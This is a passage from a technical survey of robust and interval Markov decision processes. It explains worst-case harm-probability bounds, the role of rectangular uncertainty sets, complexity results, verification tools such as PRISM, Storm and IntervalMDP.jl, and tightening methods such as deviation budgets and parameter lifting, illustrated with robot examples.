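A worst case may not exist when the uncertainty sets are more general than intervals. In an example adapted from Meggendorfer and colleagues, a process comes to harm with probability p at each step, reaches safety with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. Nature chooses p, which may be zero. For p > 0 the harm probability is p / (p + p²) = 1 / (1 + p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks. At p = 0 the process never moves, so the harm probability is 0. The harm probability can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to it. With intervals a worst case always exists, because some corner of the set is always among the worst choices.

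Intervals that include zero also make it harder to know when to stop iterating, since nature can trap the run in part of an end component. Merging the whole component would then give a single value to states whose values differ. For minimising a total cost, which includes the probability of harm as a special case, Meggendorfer and colleagues' method may have to check every possible pattern of removed transitions, and the number of patterns grows exponentially. They conjecture that a better method exists. The one-round check of a guessed bound remains valid, but the search may never find a guess that passes.

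### Which automata are sound

Zeros cause a further problem for properties of infinite runs. The automata for such properties are often nondeterministic, meaning they can have several possible next states and accept a run if some sequence of choices succeeds. Making an automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially, so model checkers tend to keep the choices and leave them to the policy in the product.

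The policy has to make these choices without knowing the future. Consider a robot that is either parked or driving at each step. Every run has the robot either park for good at some point or drive infinitely often, so the probability that one of the two happens is 1. A nondeterministic automaton can check this with two modes. At any step, it may switch permanently to a mode that rejects the run if the robot drives after that. If it never switches, it accepts only if the robot drives infinitely often.

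Suppose a parked robot drives off at each step with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and then parks again. It will certainly keep driving off, so the policy never bets and the automaton accepts. If the interval instead runs from 0 to 1, nature can keep the robot parked until the policy bets and then make it drive. The product then assigns a guaranteed probability of 0 to a statement that is always true.

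Bahmani and colleagues determined which automata avoid this error. For stable interval MDPs, where every possible transition has a lower bound above zero, being "good for MDPs" is enough, meaning that a policy can resolve the automaton's choices without loss in every ordinary MDP. The betting automaton meets this condition. For unstable models, the automaton has to be "good for games", meaning that someone who sees only the past can make its choices successfully against an adversary. Deterministic automata are always good for games.

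An unsuitable automaton can only understate the guaranteed probability that a policy satisfies the property, because every run it accepts satisfies the property. The guarantee is therefore still valid, but it may be too low to be useful, as in the example.

Stable models also allow a shortcut in which the software finds the end components where a policy can satisfy the property for certain, merges them into a target, and computes the probability of reaching it. In an unstable model, this can give the wrong probability. Bahmani and colleagues give an example in which a policy can satisfy the property with probability 2/3, but one chosen to reach the states where success is certain satisfies it with probability only 1/3.

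They implemented two algorithms for stable models. The first iterates from below and above, and multiplies the upper values by a factor slightly below one in every round so that they cannot get stuck in a cycle. The upper values are then no longer true upper bounds. When they meet the lower values, the algorithm returns the lower ones, which are valid guarantees of success. A factor close enough to one gives any desired precision, but the theorem does not provide a way to calculate how close it must be.

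The second algorithm improves nature's choices instead of the policy. It fixes a transition function, finds the best policy for it with a linear program, updates the transition function by sorting, and repeats until nothing improves. The final answer is exact if there are no rounding errors. The intermediate values fall towards it from above, so stopping early would overstate the probability of success.

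The experiments used models of a drone and a spacecraft with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions. On a model with 1,600 states, the second algorithm converged after about five rounds, and the first converged to the same value. Their total running times were comparable because each round of the second takes longer. Running time depended on the property being checked as well as on the size of the model. One of the slowest properties to check required the drone to eventually stay in its target region forever and never enter a deadlock.

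### PRISM, Storm and IntervalMDP.jl in 2026

Of the three checkers, PRISM has the most convenient input language for interval models and supports the widest range of properties: reaching a state with or without a step limit, general temporal-logic formulas, and expected rewards until a target. It can also export the policy it finds. For ordinary models, PRISM can use a compressed representation that handles extremely large state spaces if they are regular enough. But PRISM's *Computation engines* lists only the explicit engine, which stores states and transitions individually, as supporting interval models. The largest of the four interval models in the benchmark above has 217,155 states.

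PRISM's default method for interval models had no sound stopping rule when Meggendorfer and colleagues tested it in 2024, and the main changes listed for version 4.11 do not include one. A user who needs a guaranteed bound on harm can set a step limit, ask for a guaranteed success probability if every run of the model ends, or check a certificate.

Storm also offers basic model checking for interval MDPs. In 2024, Suilen and colleagues judged it slightly less advanced than PRISM's. Storm is stronger on parametric models, where several transitions can depend on the same unknown quantity. Users can build interval models in Python with Stormvogel, a package from the Storm project, as Stormvogel's *Parametric and Interval Models* demonstrates. Meggendorfer and colleagues did not time Storm's own interval routines, so their benchmarks do not show how fast those routines are compared with PRISM's.

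IntervalMDP.jl is designed for speed. Its graphics-card version has handled models with tens of millions of transitions, far more than the PRISM benchmarks contain. In their 2024 comparison, Meggendorfer and colleagues list it as supporting reachability and discounted rewards, and describe its stopping rule as unsound, like PRISM's. They could not compare running times because the program ran out of memory while loading each of the four benchmark models on their 16 GB machine. They suspect the cause is its input format, which lists every transition instead of describing the system in a compact language. IntervalMDP.jl is better suited to models that another program generates as large tables, such as finite approximations of continuous systems.

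## 2007 to 2026: what is lost when rectangularity is dropped

Engineers often know that several transition probabilities depend on one unknown quantity, such as a robot's grip. An uncertainty set that respects this link is usually not rectangular. Le Tallec collected counterexamples and hardness results for such sets in a 2007 thesis, and Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem published the standard results in 2013. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann restate the main ones: every optimal policy may need memory and randomisation, and computing the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard. These results assume discounted rewards and a static nature, which keeps one transition function for the whole run, but most of the problems also arise for harm probabilities.

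### Memory, randomisation and the starting point

Suppose a robot has to choose between corridors A and B on its way out and again on its way back. One corridor has a loose cable across it, the same one both times, and nobody knows which. Driving over the cable causes harm with probability 0.5, and otherwise the robot feels a bump. The uncertainty set has only two members, but the lowest upper harm probability depends on what kind of policy we allow:

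| Memory | Randomisation | Lowest upper harm probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | 50% |
| yes | no | 50% |
| no | yes | 43.75% |
| yes | yes | 25% |

Without memory or randomization, the robot does best to take A on the way out and B on the way back, so it crosses the cable exactly once and the probability of harm is 50%. Memory alone doesn't help, because in the worst case the cable is in whichever corridor the robot takes first. Tossing a coin for each trip, without memory, lowers the probability to 1 − 0.75², or 43.75%. With both, the robot tosses a coin on the way out and chooses its corridor back based on whether it felt a bump. Only the trip out is then risky, so the probability of harm is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

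Grand-Clément proves that memory is needed, using a similar example with discounted rewards. With discounting, a policy can stop using its memory after some time and still be nearly optimal, but the closer to optimal it must be, the longer it needs its memory.

The best policy can also depend on how the run starts. Suppose a warehouse has two aisles, and an unknown share p of the traffic uses the north aisle while the rest uses the south aisle. Crossing an aisle causes harm with probability 0.2 times that aisle's share of the traffic. A robot that starts in the north has to cross the north aisle. One that starts in the south can cross the south aisle or take an outdoor route, where the probability of harm is 0.1.

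If the robot starts in the south, the outdoor route is better, with an upper harm probability of 10% compared with 20% for the aisle. If it is equally likely to start in either place, the aisle is better. Its harm probability is 0.5 × 0.2p + 0.5 × 0.2(1 − p) = 10% for every p, because heavy traffic in one aisle means light traffic in the other. The outdoor route's upper harm probability is then 15%, which occurs when all the traffic is in the north. No policy, even one with memory, is best for both starting distributions. This is the time consistency problem again, since a robot that planned to use the aisle would switch to the outdoor route on learning that it is in the south.

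### Why a single policy can be hard to evaluate

Finding the worst case can be intractable even when the policy is fixed. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors based on Hamiltonian cycles. In a network of one-way streets, a Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-hard. The proof converts any network into a robust MDP whose worst case shows whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, so an efficient method for computing worst cases would also solve this NP-hard problem efficiently.

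The original proof counts discounted visits to the starting point. We can turn it into a proof about harm by treating the discount factor, here 0.9, as the probability of getting through a step without a breakdown:

1. A robot leaves its base, which is one of N junctions. At each step it breaks down with probability 0.1, which counts as harm. Otherwise it moves along a street to another junction. The run ends safely when it returns to base. The robot has no choices to make, so there is only one policy.
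2. Nature chooses how likely the robot is to take each street if it doesn't break down. The probabilities of the streets out of each junction must sum to one, and so must the probabilities of the streets into each junction. These constraints are linear, so the uncertainty set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides. It is not rectangular, because the condition on incoming streets links the choices at different junctions.
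3. Without breakdowns, a robot that kept driving would spend equal time at all the junctions it can reach from the base, because of the condition on incoming streets. It would therefore return to base after at most N steps on average.
4. If the round trip takes T steps, the robot gets home with probability 0.9ᵀ. For a given average trip length, the average of 0.9ᵀ is lowest when T never varies. The harm probability is therefore at most 1 − 0.9ᴺ, and it reaches this value only if every trip takes exactly N steps.
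5. If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, nature can send the robot around it, and the harm probability is exactly 1 − 0.9ᴺ.
6. Conversely, suppose that nature can reach 1 − 0.9ᴺ. By a theorem of Birkhoff, its probabilities are a weighted average of fixed plans, each of which pairs every junction with a different next junction. Such a plan divides the network into separate loops. The loop through the base must contain all N junctions, since a shorter one would sometimes bring the robot home early. This loop is a Hamiltonian cycle.

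For four junctions, the critical value is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.39%. If the only streets run back and forth within two separate pairs of junctions, the robot always returns home after two steps, and the harm probability is 19%.

Convexity does not help because the harm probability is not linear in the transition probabilities. It is not linear in the policy either, yet ordinary MDPs are easy to solve. Grand-Clément attributes the difference to the sets over which we optimise. The set of stationary policies is rectangular because the action in each state can be chosen independently, whereas a general uncertainty set can link the transition probabilities of different states. When the transition probabilities are known exactly and only the rewards are uncertain, rectangularity is not needed because the return is linear in the rewards.

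### s-rectangular sets and the last action

In an s-rectangular set, nature chooses independently in each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can be linked. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem introduced the name for what Le Tallec had called state-rectangular sets. For a fixed stationary policy, nature again faces an ordinary MDP, in which its move in each state is to choose the transition distributions for all the actions there, so we can evaluate the policy by dynamic programming.

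Choosing the best policy is harder, and it matters whether nature sees the latest action, as the earlier example of a robot at a fork showed. In the original version of that example, by Suilen and colleagues, the agent maximises reward. Action a leads to a state worth 50 with probability x and otherwise to one worth 100, and action b has these probabilities swapped, with x between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action, it can limit the expected reward to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. If it doesn't, its best choice is x = 0.5, which gives 75. In that case the agent can guarantee 75 by tossing a fair coin, but only 55 by always picking the same action.

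The usual results for s-rectangular sets assume that nature does not see the action. This is reasonable for a fixed physical quantity such as friction, which cannot react to a randomly chosen action, but not for an opponent who watches the robot move.

The example also shows why convexity matters. When x can be anywhere in the interval, nature can choose 0.5, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. If x can be only 0.1 or 0.9, tossing a coin still guarantees 75 in a single round, but an agent that faces the same choice repeatedly can learn which action is better, so the best policy needs memory.

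Ho and colleagues study sets in which the errors for all actions in a state share one budget. Suppose two actions each have an estimated harm probability of 10%, and nature can raise these by 10 percentage points in total. If the robot always takes the same action, nature can add all 10 points to that action, and the upper harm probability is 20%. If the robot chooses by tossing a coin, it takes each action with probability one half, so the 10 points add only 5 to the overall harm probability, and the upper bound is 15%. That bound applies before the toss, and afterwards the upper harm probability of the selected action is 20% again.

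The best mixture can require irrational probabilities, which software can only approximate. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and two actions in which the optimal policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73.2%. However, an optimal policy rarely has to mix many actions. If one unknown quantity determines all the probabilities in a state linearly, as x does above, two actions are enough.

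Each update now requires solving a small game between the policy and nature, which takes more computation than sorting the next states. For several common kinds of error budget, Ho and colleagues reduce this game to simpler problems that their algorithms solve several orders of magnitude faster than commercial software. The total running time is often only a logarithmic factor longer than for an ordinary MDP.

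This theory also uses discounting. However, the earlier argument for harm without a deadline also holds for closed, convex s-rectangular sets if the policy picks the mixture of actions that minimises the worst-case expected value of V at the next step.

Suilen and colleagues summarise the 2013 results for discounted rewards and static nature as follows. The last column refers to the evaluation of a fixed policy.

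| Uncertainty set | Rectangularity | Policies that suffice | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| convex | (s,a)-rectangular | stationary, deterministic | polynomial |
| convex | s-rectangular | stationary, randomised | polynomial |
| convex | none | with memory, randomised | NP-hard |
| nonconvex | (s,a)-rectangular | stationary, deterministic | NP-hard |
| nonconvex | s-rectangular | with memory, randomised | NP-hard |
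| nonconvex | none | with memory, randomised | NP-hard |

NP-hardness is a worst-case result for each type of set, and some nonconvex sets are easy. If the set is a short list of transition functions, we can evaluate a policy under each one and take the highest harm probability. If the set is rectangular and lists a few distributions for each state and action, we can solve the inner problem by trying each distribution.

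### When a Bellman equation gives the right value

We can write down a robust Bellman equation for any uncertainty set, rectangular or not, and with discounting it always has exactly one solution. But this solution may not be the true worst-case value, because the equation lets nature choose separately in each state. Grand-Clément proves exactly when the two agree. For a closed uncertainty set U, the following statements are equivalent:

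- **Dynamic programming.** For all rewards, all discount factors below one and all starting distributions, the solution of the Bellman equation gives the best worst-case value over the convex hull of U. The convex hull consists of all weighted averages of members of U.
- **Simultaneous solvability.** However we assign a score w(s, a, s′) to each transition, some single member of U is worst in every state at once:

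  ⋂ₛ argmax_{P ∈ U} Σₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · w(s, a, s′) ≠ ∅.

- **Rectangularity.** The convex hull of U is s-rectangular.

Here argmax is the set of members of U with the highest total score in state s, and the condition requires that at least one member of U belong to this set for every s. In the earlier example of a robot that carries a load in two legs, the same grip strength p applies to both. Suppose nature's score rises with p on the first leg and falls with p on the second. The highest p is then worst on the first leg and the lowest p is worst on the second, so no member of U is worst in both states.

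To prove that dynamic programming implies simultaneous solvability, Grand-Clément sets the discount factor to zero, so that only the first step counts, and picks rewards for which choosing actions uniformly at random is optimal. The Bellman equation adds up each state's worst case, and this sum is correct only if some member of U attains all of them together. Simultaneous solvability in turn implies rectangularity. If the convex hull of U were not rectangular, some combination of its parts would lie outside it. A plane would separate this combination from the hull, and the plane's coefficients would be scores for which no member of U is worst in every state at once. The remaining implication, from rectangularity to dynamic programming, follows from the known theory of s-rectangular sets.

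The theorem refers to the convex hull because a set can have gaps that don't affect the worst case. Suppose two unknown probabilities p and q belong to different states, and the set contains the four pairs in which each is 0 or 1, plus the pair (½, ½). This set isn't rectangular, because it contains (0, 0) and (½, ½) but not (0, ½). Its convex hull is the full square, which is rectangular, and some corner is always at least as bad as the middle point.

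A similar theorem holds for (s,a)-rectangular sets, with a single member that is worst for all state-action pairs at once. Grand-Clément also proves a necessary condition for problems with at least two states and two actions. If a closed and convex set guarantees, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, a policy that is best from every starting distribution, then the set must be s-rectangular.

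Bounding harm involves one objective rather than all possible rewards, and for one objective the Bellman equation can be exact even if the set is far from rectangular. Suppose the delivery robot carries a load of unknown weight w, scaled between 0 and 1, and every collision and disturbance probability rises linearly from its lower bound at w = 0 to its upper bound at w = 1. The set is a line segment, so it isn't rectangular. But the heaviest load is worst in every state, so the bounds of 7.23% for fast and 6.29% for slow are exact.

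If a heavier load instead makes recovery safer, so that the collision probability in recovery falls from 0.15 to 0.05 as w rises, the worst weight differs between states. The true upper harm probabilities are then 4.94% for fast and 5.15% for slow, so fast is now the better policy. The Bellman equation still gives 7.23% for fast and 6.29% for slow, so slow looks better.

To test whether a bound for a fixed policy is exact, engineers can run robust value iteration on the rectangular hull, collect the worst distribution for each state, and check whether a single member of the original set contains them all. If one does, and every run under it eventually ends, the bound is exact. If none does, the bound is still valid but may be too high.

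The theorem also does not rule out sets that work only with certain rewards. Grand-Clément points to rewards that do not depend on the next state, for which several non-rectangular models remain tractable. The probability of harm can be expressed with such rewards if we assign the penalty to the unsafe state rather than to the transition into it.

### Two transition functions are enough

When the uncertainty set contains only two transition functions, any stationary policy is easy to evaluate, but finding the best one can still be hard. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proves this for policies that depend only on the current state and the time. The proof uses undiscounted costs summed over a fixed number of steps, but we can convert the basic idea into a statement about harm.

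Suppose a robot is sent to one of four rooms at random, and each room has a left and a right door. A cable lies either behind all the left doors or behind all the right ones. Crossing it causes harm with probability 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2, depending on the room. If the robot goes left in the rooms with 0.5 and 0.2 and right in the other two, its harm probability is (0.5 + 0.2) / 4 = 17.5% if the cable is on the left, and (0.4 + 0.3) / 4 = 17.5% if it is on the right. No policy has a lower worst-case probability, because the two probabilities always sum to 35%.

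This solution divides the four numbers into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether a long list of numbers has such a division is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. Finding the best deterministic policy for many rooms is therefore NP-hard too. Tossing a coin at every door avoids the search, since it always gives 17.5%. Li extends the result to randomised policies by adding a second decision to each task, with a penalty that a policy without memory can avoid only by not randomising.

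Li's examples would be much easier for a policy with memory. The robot faces all the tasks in one run, so it could learn from the first outcome which transition function is the true one. Li excludes policies with memory because the space needed to store them can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Li points out that the dynamic formulation, in which nature chooses again during the run, has dynamic programming equations for any uncertainty set. But its bound can be much higher. If nature can choose the side of the cable separately for each room, every deterministic policy has an upper harm probability of (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 4 = 35%, twice that of the best policy when all the cables are on the same side.

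### Gradient methods can get stuck

Projected subgradient descent seems to avoid these difficulties because it doesn't need a Bellman equation for the whole uncertainty set. It finds the worst transition function for the current policy, changes the action probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the cost under that function, and repeats. Several papers claimed that, with small enough steps, it comes close to the best policy for any closed uncertainty set if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

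Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, disproved this claim, which Kitamura had also made in an earlier paper with other coauthors. Their counterexample has three states, two actions, two transition functions and a discount factor of 0.9. The worst-case cost is 0.1 for always choosing one action and 0.505 for always choosing the other. If the method starts from the worse policy and takes small steps, it stays close to that policy forever.

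An example by Li, with its costs rescaled to harm probabilities, shows how this can happen. A robot first chooses route A or B, then reads a sign and chooses a speed. The harm probabilities are:

| Route | Fast | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 0% |

Under one transition function the signs name the correct route, and under the other they are swapped. The policy has no memory, so it sees only the sign when it chooses a speed. Taking route B slowly never causes harm. But if the method starts with a policy that always takes A and drives fast, switching to B in a tenth of runs raises the upper harm probability from 5% to 5.5%. Driving slowly more often doesn't help until more than a third of runs use B. Until then, the upper harm probability keeps rising even with the best choice of speed, reaching 6.7% before it starts to fall. A method that takes only small steps that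 each lower this probability therefore never gets past the peak. A robot that remembered its route would not have this problem.

Kitamura and colleagues also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when the set is a finite list of transition functions, so no other efficient method can be expected to succeed on all such problems. They show that subgradient descent does work for discounted costs if either every policy has a unique worst transition function or a robust version of the usual action values exists, as it does for (s,a)-rectangular sets.

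Li shows that if the transition functions come from a finite list and every policy has a unique worst one, it must be the same one for all policies, so the problem is an ordinary MDP. Kitamura and colleagues describe s-rectangular sets as an open problem, although Li had sketched a possible proof for those that are closed and convex.

If the method gets stuck on a policy, the engineers still have a valid bound for that policy if they can evaluate it exactly. With a short list of transition functions, they can compute the policy's harm probability under each one and report the highest. In the example with the signs, the 5% bound is correct, but the method does not show that a policy with zero harm exists.

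## 2012 to 2026: how pessimistic rectangular bounds are, and ways to tighten them

A rectangular bound on harm can be high because the intervals are wide enough to include a dangerous system that really is possible, or because the worst case combines probabilities that cannot occur together. Better data can narrow the intervals, but ruling out incompatible probabilities requires a better model of how they are linked. Since 2012, researchers have proposed several such models, and most are still solved with robust value iteration, either by adding states or by solving many smaller problems.

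### Wide intervals and incompatible values

Suppose a machine runs for 100 steps and comes to harm at each step with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01. The probability of harm over the whole run is then between 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63.4%. Rectangularity does not cause this range, because even if the hazard has to be the same at every step, nature can choose 0.01 throughout and reach 63.4%.

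The robot that carries a load in two legs has the other problem. If its grip holds with the same probability p on both legs, continuing over the walkway causes harm with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, but the rectangular hull gives a bound of 0.81. If the robot does the job three times, the probability of at least one harmful fall is at most 1 − 0.75³, or 57.8%, when both legs share p. The hull's bound is 1 − 0.19³, or 99.3%, which is almost useless.

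The excess vanishes when one value of the unknown is worst in every state, as with the delivery robot's load of unknown weight. Suppose a fall on the first leg also causes harm. With a shared p, the harm probability is 1 − p², which is highest at p = 0.1. The hull allows two different values, but the worst choice is 0.1 for both, so both calculations give 99%. Engineers can therefore check whether increasing each unknown quantity changes the risk in the same direction in every state before they look for a tighter method. If it does, only narrower intervals will lower the bound.

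Using an s-rectangular hull instead of an (s,a)-rectangular one rarely makes the bound less pessimistic. A policy that never randomises uses only one action in each state, so both hulls give the same bound for it.

### A budget of deviations

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) let nature depart from the engineers' best estimate at most D times during a run. Each state has a nominal distribution, which is this estimate, and an uncertainty set around it. The model is an ordinary MDP when D = 0 and the usual robust MDP when D equals the number of steps.

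For the two-leg robot, let the nominal value of p be 0.5. With no deviations, the harm probability of continuing is 0.25. With one deviation, nature can either strengthen the grip on the first leg or weaken it on the second, and both choices give 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With two deviations, it can do both, and the bound is again the rectangular one, 0.81.

To compute the bound, we add the number of remaining deviations d to the state. For d ≥ 1, the harm probability satisfies

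V(s, d) = minₐ max { Σ p̂(s′) · V(s′, d), max_p Σ p(s′) · V(s′, d − 1) },

where p̂ is the nominal distribution for s and a, and p ranges over U(s, a). In the first term nature saves its deviation for later, and in the second it spends one now. When d = 0, only the first term remains. The model needs D + 1 copies of every state, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to D.

For the delivery robot, with the midpoints of its intervals as nominal values, the results are:

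| Deviations allowed | Best action at the start | Upper harm probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | fast | 4.05% |
| 1 | slow | 5.36% |
| 2 | slow | 5.79% |
| no limit | slow | 6.29% |

A single deviation is enough to make slow the better choice. In the worst case, the deviation comes after the robot is disturbed and makes the recovery more dangerous.

The policy that achieves 5.36% goes slow until nature has used its deviation and fast afterwards, so the robot has to notice when a deviation occurs. Grand-Clément stresses that this is a major departure from other robust MDPs, where the decision maker sees only states and actions. Mannor and colleagues describe it as realistic when there is an external signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or when the deviation produces outcomes that are very unlikely under the nominal distribution. The delivery robot has neither kind of evidence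 if its collision probability during recovery rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

However, the bound for a policy that ignores the counter is valid even if nobody can observe deviations, because only nature uses the counter. With one deviation, the upper bound on the probability of harm from always going slow is 5.39%, so the delivery robot loses almost nothing by not knowing whether the deviation has occurred.

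In another version of the model, nature must decide in advance which states deviate. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a nominal harm probability of 0.1, and nature can raise it to 0.5 in only one of them. The bound is 0.5 if nature can choose the room after the robot enters, but 0.3 if it must choose beforehand. However, Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard when nature must choose beforehand, even if each state's uncertainty set is a line segment.

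**Choosing the budget.** Mannor and colleagues also show how to choose D if deviations occur independently. Let m be the expected number of deviations in a run and L = ln(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of deviations is then at most

m + (L/3) · (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)).

Suppose the machine with 100 steps has a nominal hazard of 0.001, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the hazard rises to as much as 0.01. Then m = 1, and for δ = 1% the formula gives 5.9, so a budget of five is enough. The harm probability with five deviations is 1 − 0.999⁹⁵ × 0.99⁵, or 13.5%. Some runs exceed the budget, so we add δ to get a bound of 14.5%, which is far below 63.4%.

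Engineers who trust the independence assumption can get a tighter bound without a budget. The average hazard per step is at most 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00109, so the probability of harm over 100 steps is at most 10.3%. A budget is more useful when deviations may be correlated but their total number is limited. Neither approach protects against a wrong nominal value. If the true hazard is 0.01 at every step, then every step deviates and the probability of harm is 63.4%.

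If small errors are common and large ones are rare, each deviation can count against nature's budget in proportion to its size. For the two-leg robot, moving p halfway from 0.5 to the end of its interval then uses half a deviation. With a total budget of one deviation, nature can use p = 0.7 on the first leg and p = 0.3 on the second, for a harm probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The software has to divide the remaining budget into a finite number of levels, so the result is approximate.

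Grand-Clément describes a related limit that comes from finance. The conditional value at risk at level λ is the average loss in the worst fraction λ of runs. It equals the highest average loss under any distribution that makes no run more than 1/λ times as likely as the nominal model does. With a factor of 1.8, the two-leg robot's nominal harm probability of 0.25 gives a bound of 0.45. If the factor applies to each step separately, the chance of a hold on the first leg and the chance of a fall on the second can both rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the bound is 0.81 again. The stepwise version is rectangular and time consistent, while the version for whole runs links all the steps and is generally harder to optimise.

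Mannor and colleagues tested their budget on a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. About ten customers arrive on a normal day, but occasionally twenty arrive at once. When the budget was close to the expected number of such rushes, the policy performed about as well as one computed from their actual probability. Preparing for no rushes and preparing for one every day both gave worse results. The experiment compared average returns, so it shows how much excessive caution reduces them but not how loose the rectangular bound was.

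Planning stays time consistent if later decisions use the remaining budget. If the software resets the budget to D whenever it re-evaluates a run, nature can deviate more times than the original plan allowed for, and the best plan can change.

### Remembering what nature has chosen

Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalised the budget in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016). In runs that have a fixed length and never visit a state twice, nature may rule out some possibilities for the states ahead as it fixes the distributions in the states along the way. An uncertainty set for such runs is k-rectangular if, for any group of states ahead, at most k different sets of possibilities can remain.

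An s-rectangular set has k = 1 because earlier choices never restrict later ones. A budget of D deviations has k = D + 1. If the two-leg robot's p can only be 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, then k = 10, because at the checkpoint either all nine values are still possible or nature has already chosen one of them. If p can be any number in the interval, no finite k is large enough.

Robust value iteration then works on pairs of a state and a remaining set, and the number of pairs is at most k times the number of states. The result is time consistent on these pairs, but following the policy requires knowing which distribution nature chose at each step. The two-leg robot would have to measure p during the first leg, which would again lower its upper harm probability to 0.21. A robot that knows only that the load has not fallen cannot achieve this.

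Grand-Clément also notes that a union of several rectangular sets may need a very large k, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to runs of unlimited length.

### Splitting the range of a shared parameter

A parametric Markov model uses formulas such as p and 1 − p as transition probabilities, so the same unknown can appear in many states. For a small model, we can derive a formula for the harm probability, here p(1 − p), and maximise it directly. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) also describes an exact method that passes the equations to a solver for nonlinear arithmetic. Exact methods become slow on large models.

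Tim Quatmann and colleagues introduced a faster method, parameter lifting, in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016). It uses rectangular bounds, but reduces their excess by splitting the range of each parameter:

1. Give every state its own copy of each parameter. The larger set includes combinations that *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) calls spurious, in which two copies of one parameter have different values.
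2. Let nature choose only between the two ends of each copy's interval. This is enough if the formulas are multi-affine, meaning that they are linear in each parameter when the others stay fixed.
3. Compute the lower and upper harm probabilities. If the original model has no actions, the new one is an ordinary MDP in which nature makes all the choices. Otherwise it is a game between the policy and nature.
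4. If the upper value is at most the threshold, the whole region of parameter values is safe. If the lower value exceeds the threshold, the whole region is unsafe. In all other cases, split the region and repeat.

For the two-leg robot, nature can still use different values of p on the two legs, but both must lie in the same part of the interval. If a part runs from l to u, its bound is u(1 − l). The largest of these bounds holds for the whole interval:

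| Equal parts of the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 | Upper bound on harm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.30 |

For an even number n of parts, the bound is 0.25 + 0.4/n, so doubling n halves the excess over 0.25. Proving that the harm probability is at most 0.26 takes 40 equal parts. If the software splits in half only the parts whose bounds still exceed 0.26, it ends up with 20 parts, most of them close to p = 0.5.

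The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of parameters, since halving the ranges of ten parameters once produces 1,024 regions. The number of states is less of an obstacle. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) reports results for models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions. In the paper's experiments, the method was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods for parametric Markov chains and quickly classified at least 95% of the parameter space as safe or unsafe.

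With 95% coverage, the worst case may still lie in the other 5%. But every undecided region has a valid upper bound, so engineers can stop at any time and report the highest bound across all regions.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) removed several of the method's restrictions on the formulas and introduced a "big-step" transformation that reduces the number of dependencies between transitions before the splitting starts. In the two-leg robot example, replacing the two legs with a single step that leads to harm with probability p(1 − p) leaves only one copy of p, so the bound is 0.25 without any splitting. In the paper's experiments, the transformation made verification up to orders of magnitude faster.

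*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) extends parameter lifting to systems in which events can happen at any moment and only harm before a deadline counts. It divides time into small steps and applies parameter lifting to the resulting MDP. Some models need additional parameters to keep nature's best choices at the ends of the intervals, but the bounds can still be made as precise as desired.

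Parameter lifting requires more knowledge than the rectangular bound, because engineers must know that the unknown value stays constant throughout the run. If the grip can change between legs, splitting the interval is not valid. Engineers also have to evaluate the same policy in every region. If the software picks the better plan for each region separately, its highest bound approaches 0.21 as the regions shrink. This is too low, because even the better plan has an upper harm probability of 0.25 when used in every region.

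The tighter bound comes from the original, non-rectangular set, so time consistency is lost. At the start, the two-leg robot again prefers to continue, but at the checkpoint it prefers to abort, so the bound of 0.25 holds only if it commits to its original plan.

### Factors that many states share

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity*, link states in a different way. They build all the transition probabilities from a small number of unknown distributions, or factors:

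P(s, a, s′) = Σ uₛₐ(i) · wᵢ(s′), summed over all factors i.

The weights uₛₐ(i) are known and sum to one for each state and action. Each factor wᵢ can be any distribution in its own set, whatever the other factors are. Suppose a warehouse robot sometimes drives over spilled oil. The engineers know how often this happens at each location and speed, but not how likely the oil is to cause a collision rather than a disturbance. If the oil has the same effect everywhere, the unknown distribution of outcomes is a single factor shared by every location.

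Goyal and Grand-Clément prove that such a model has an optimal robust policy that is deterministic and efficient to compute, and describe the approach as "significantly less conservative" than earlier ones. But *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that the links between states do not lower the worst case if the rewards do not depend on the next state, so a fixed policy has the same worst case over the factor-based set as over its (s,a)-rectangular hull. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

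The reason is visible in the inner problem. For any estimate V of the harm probabilities,

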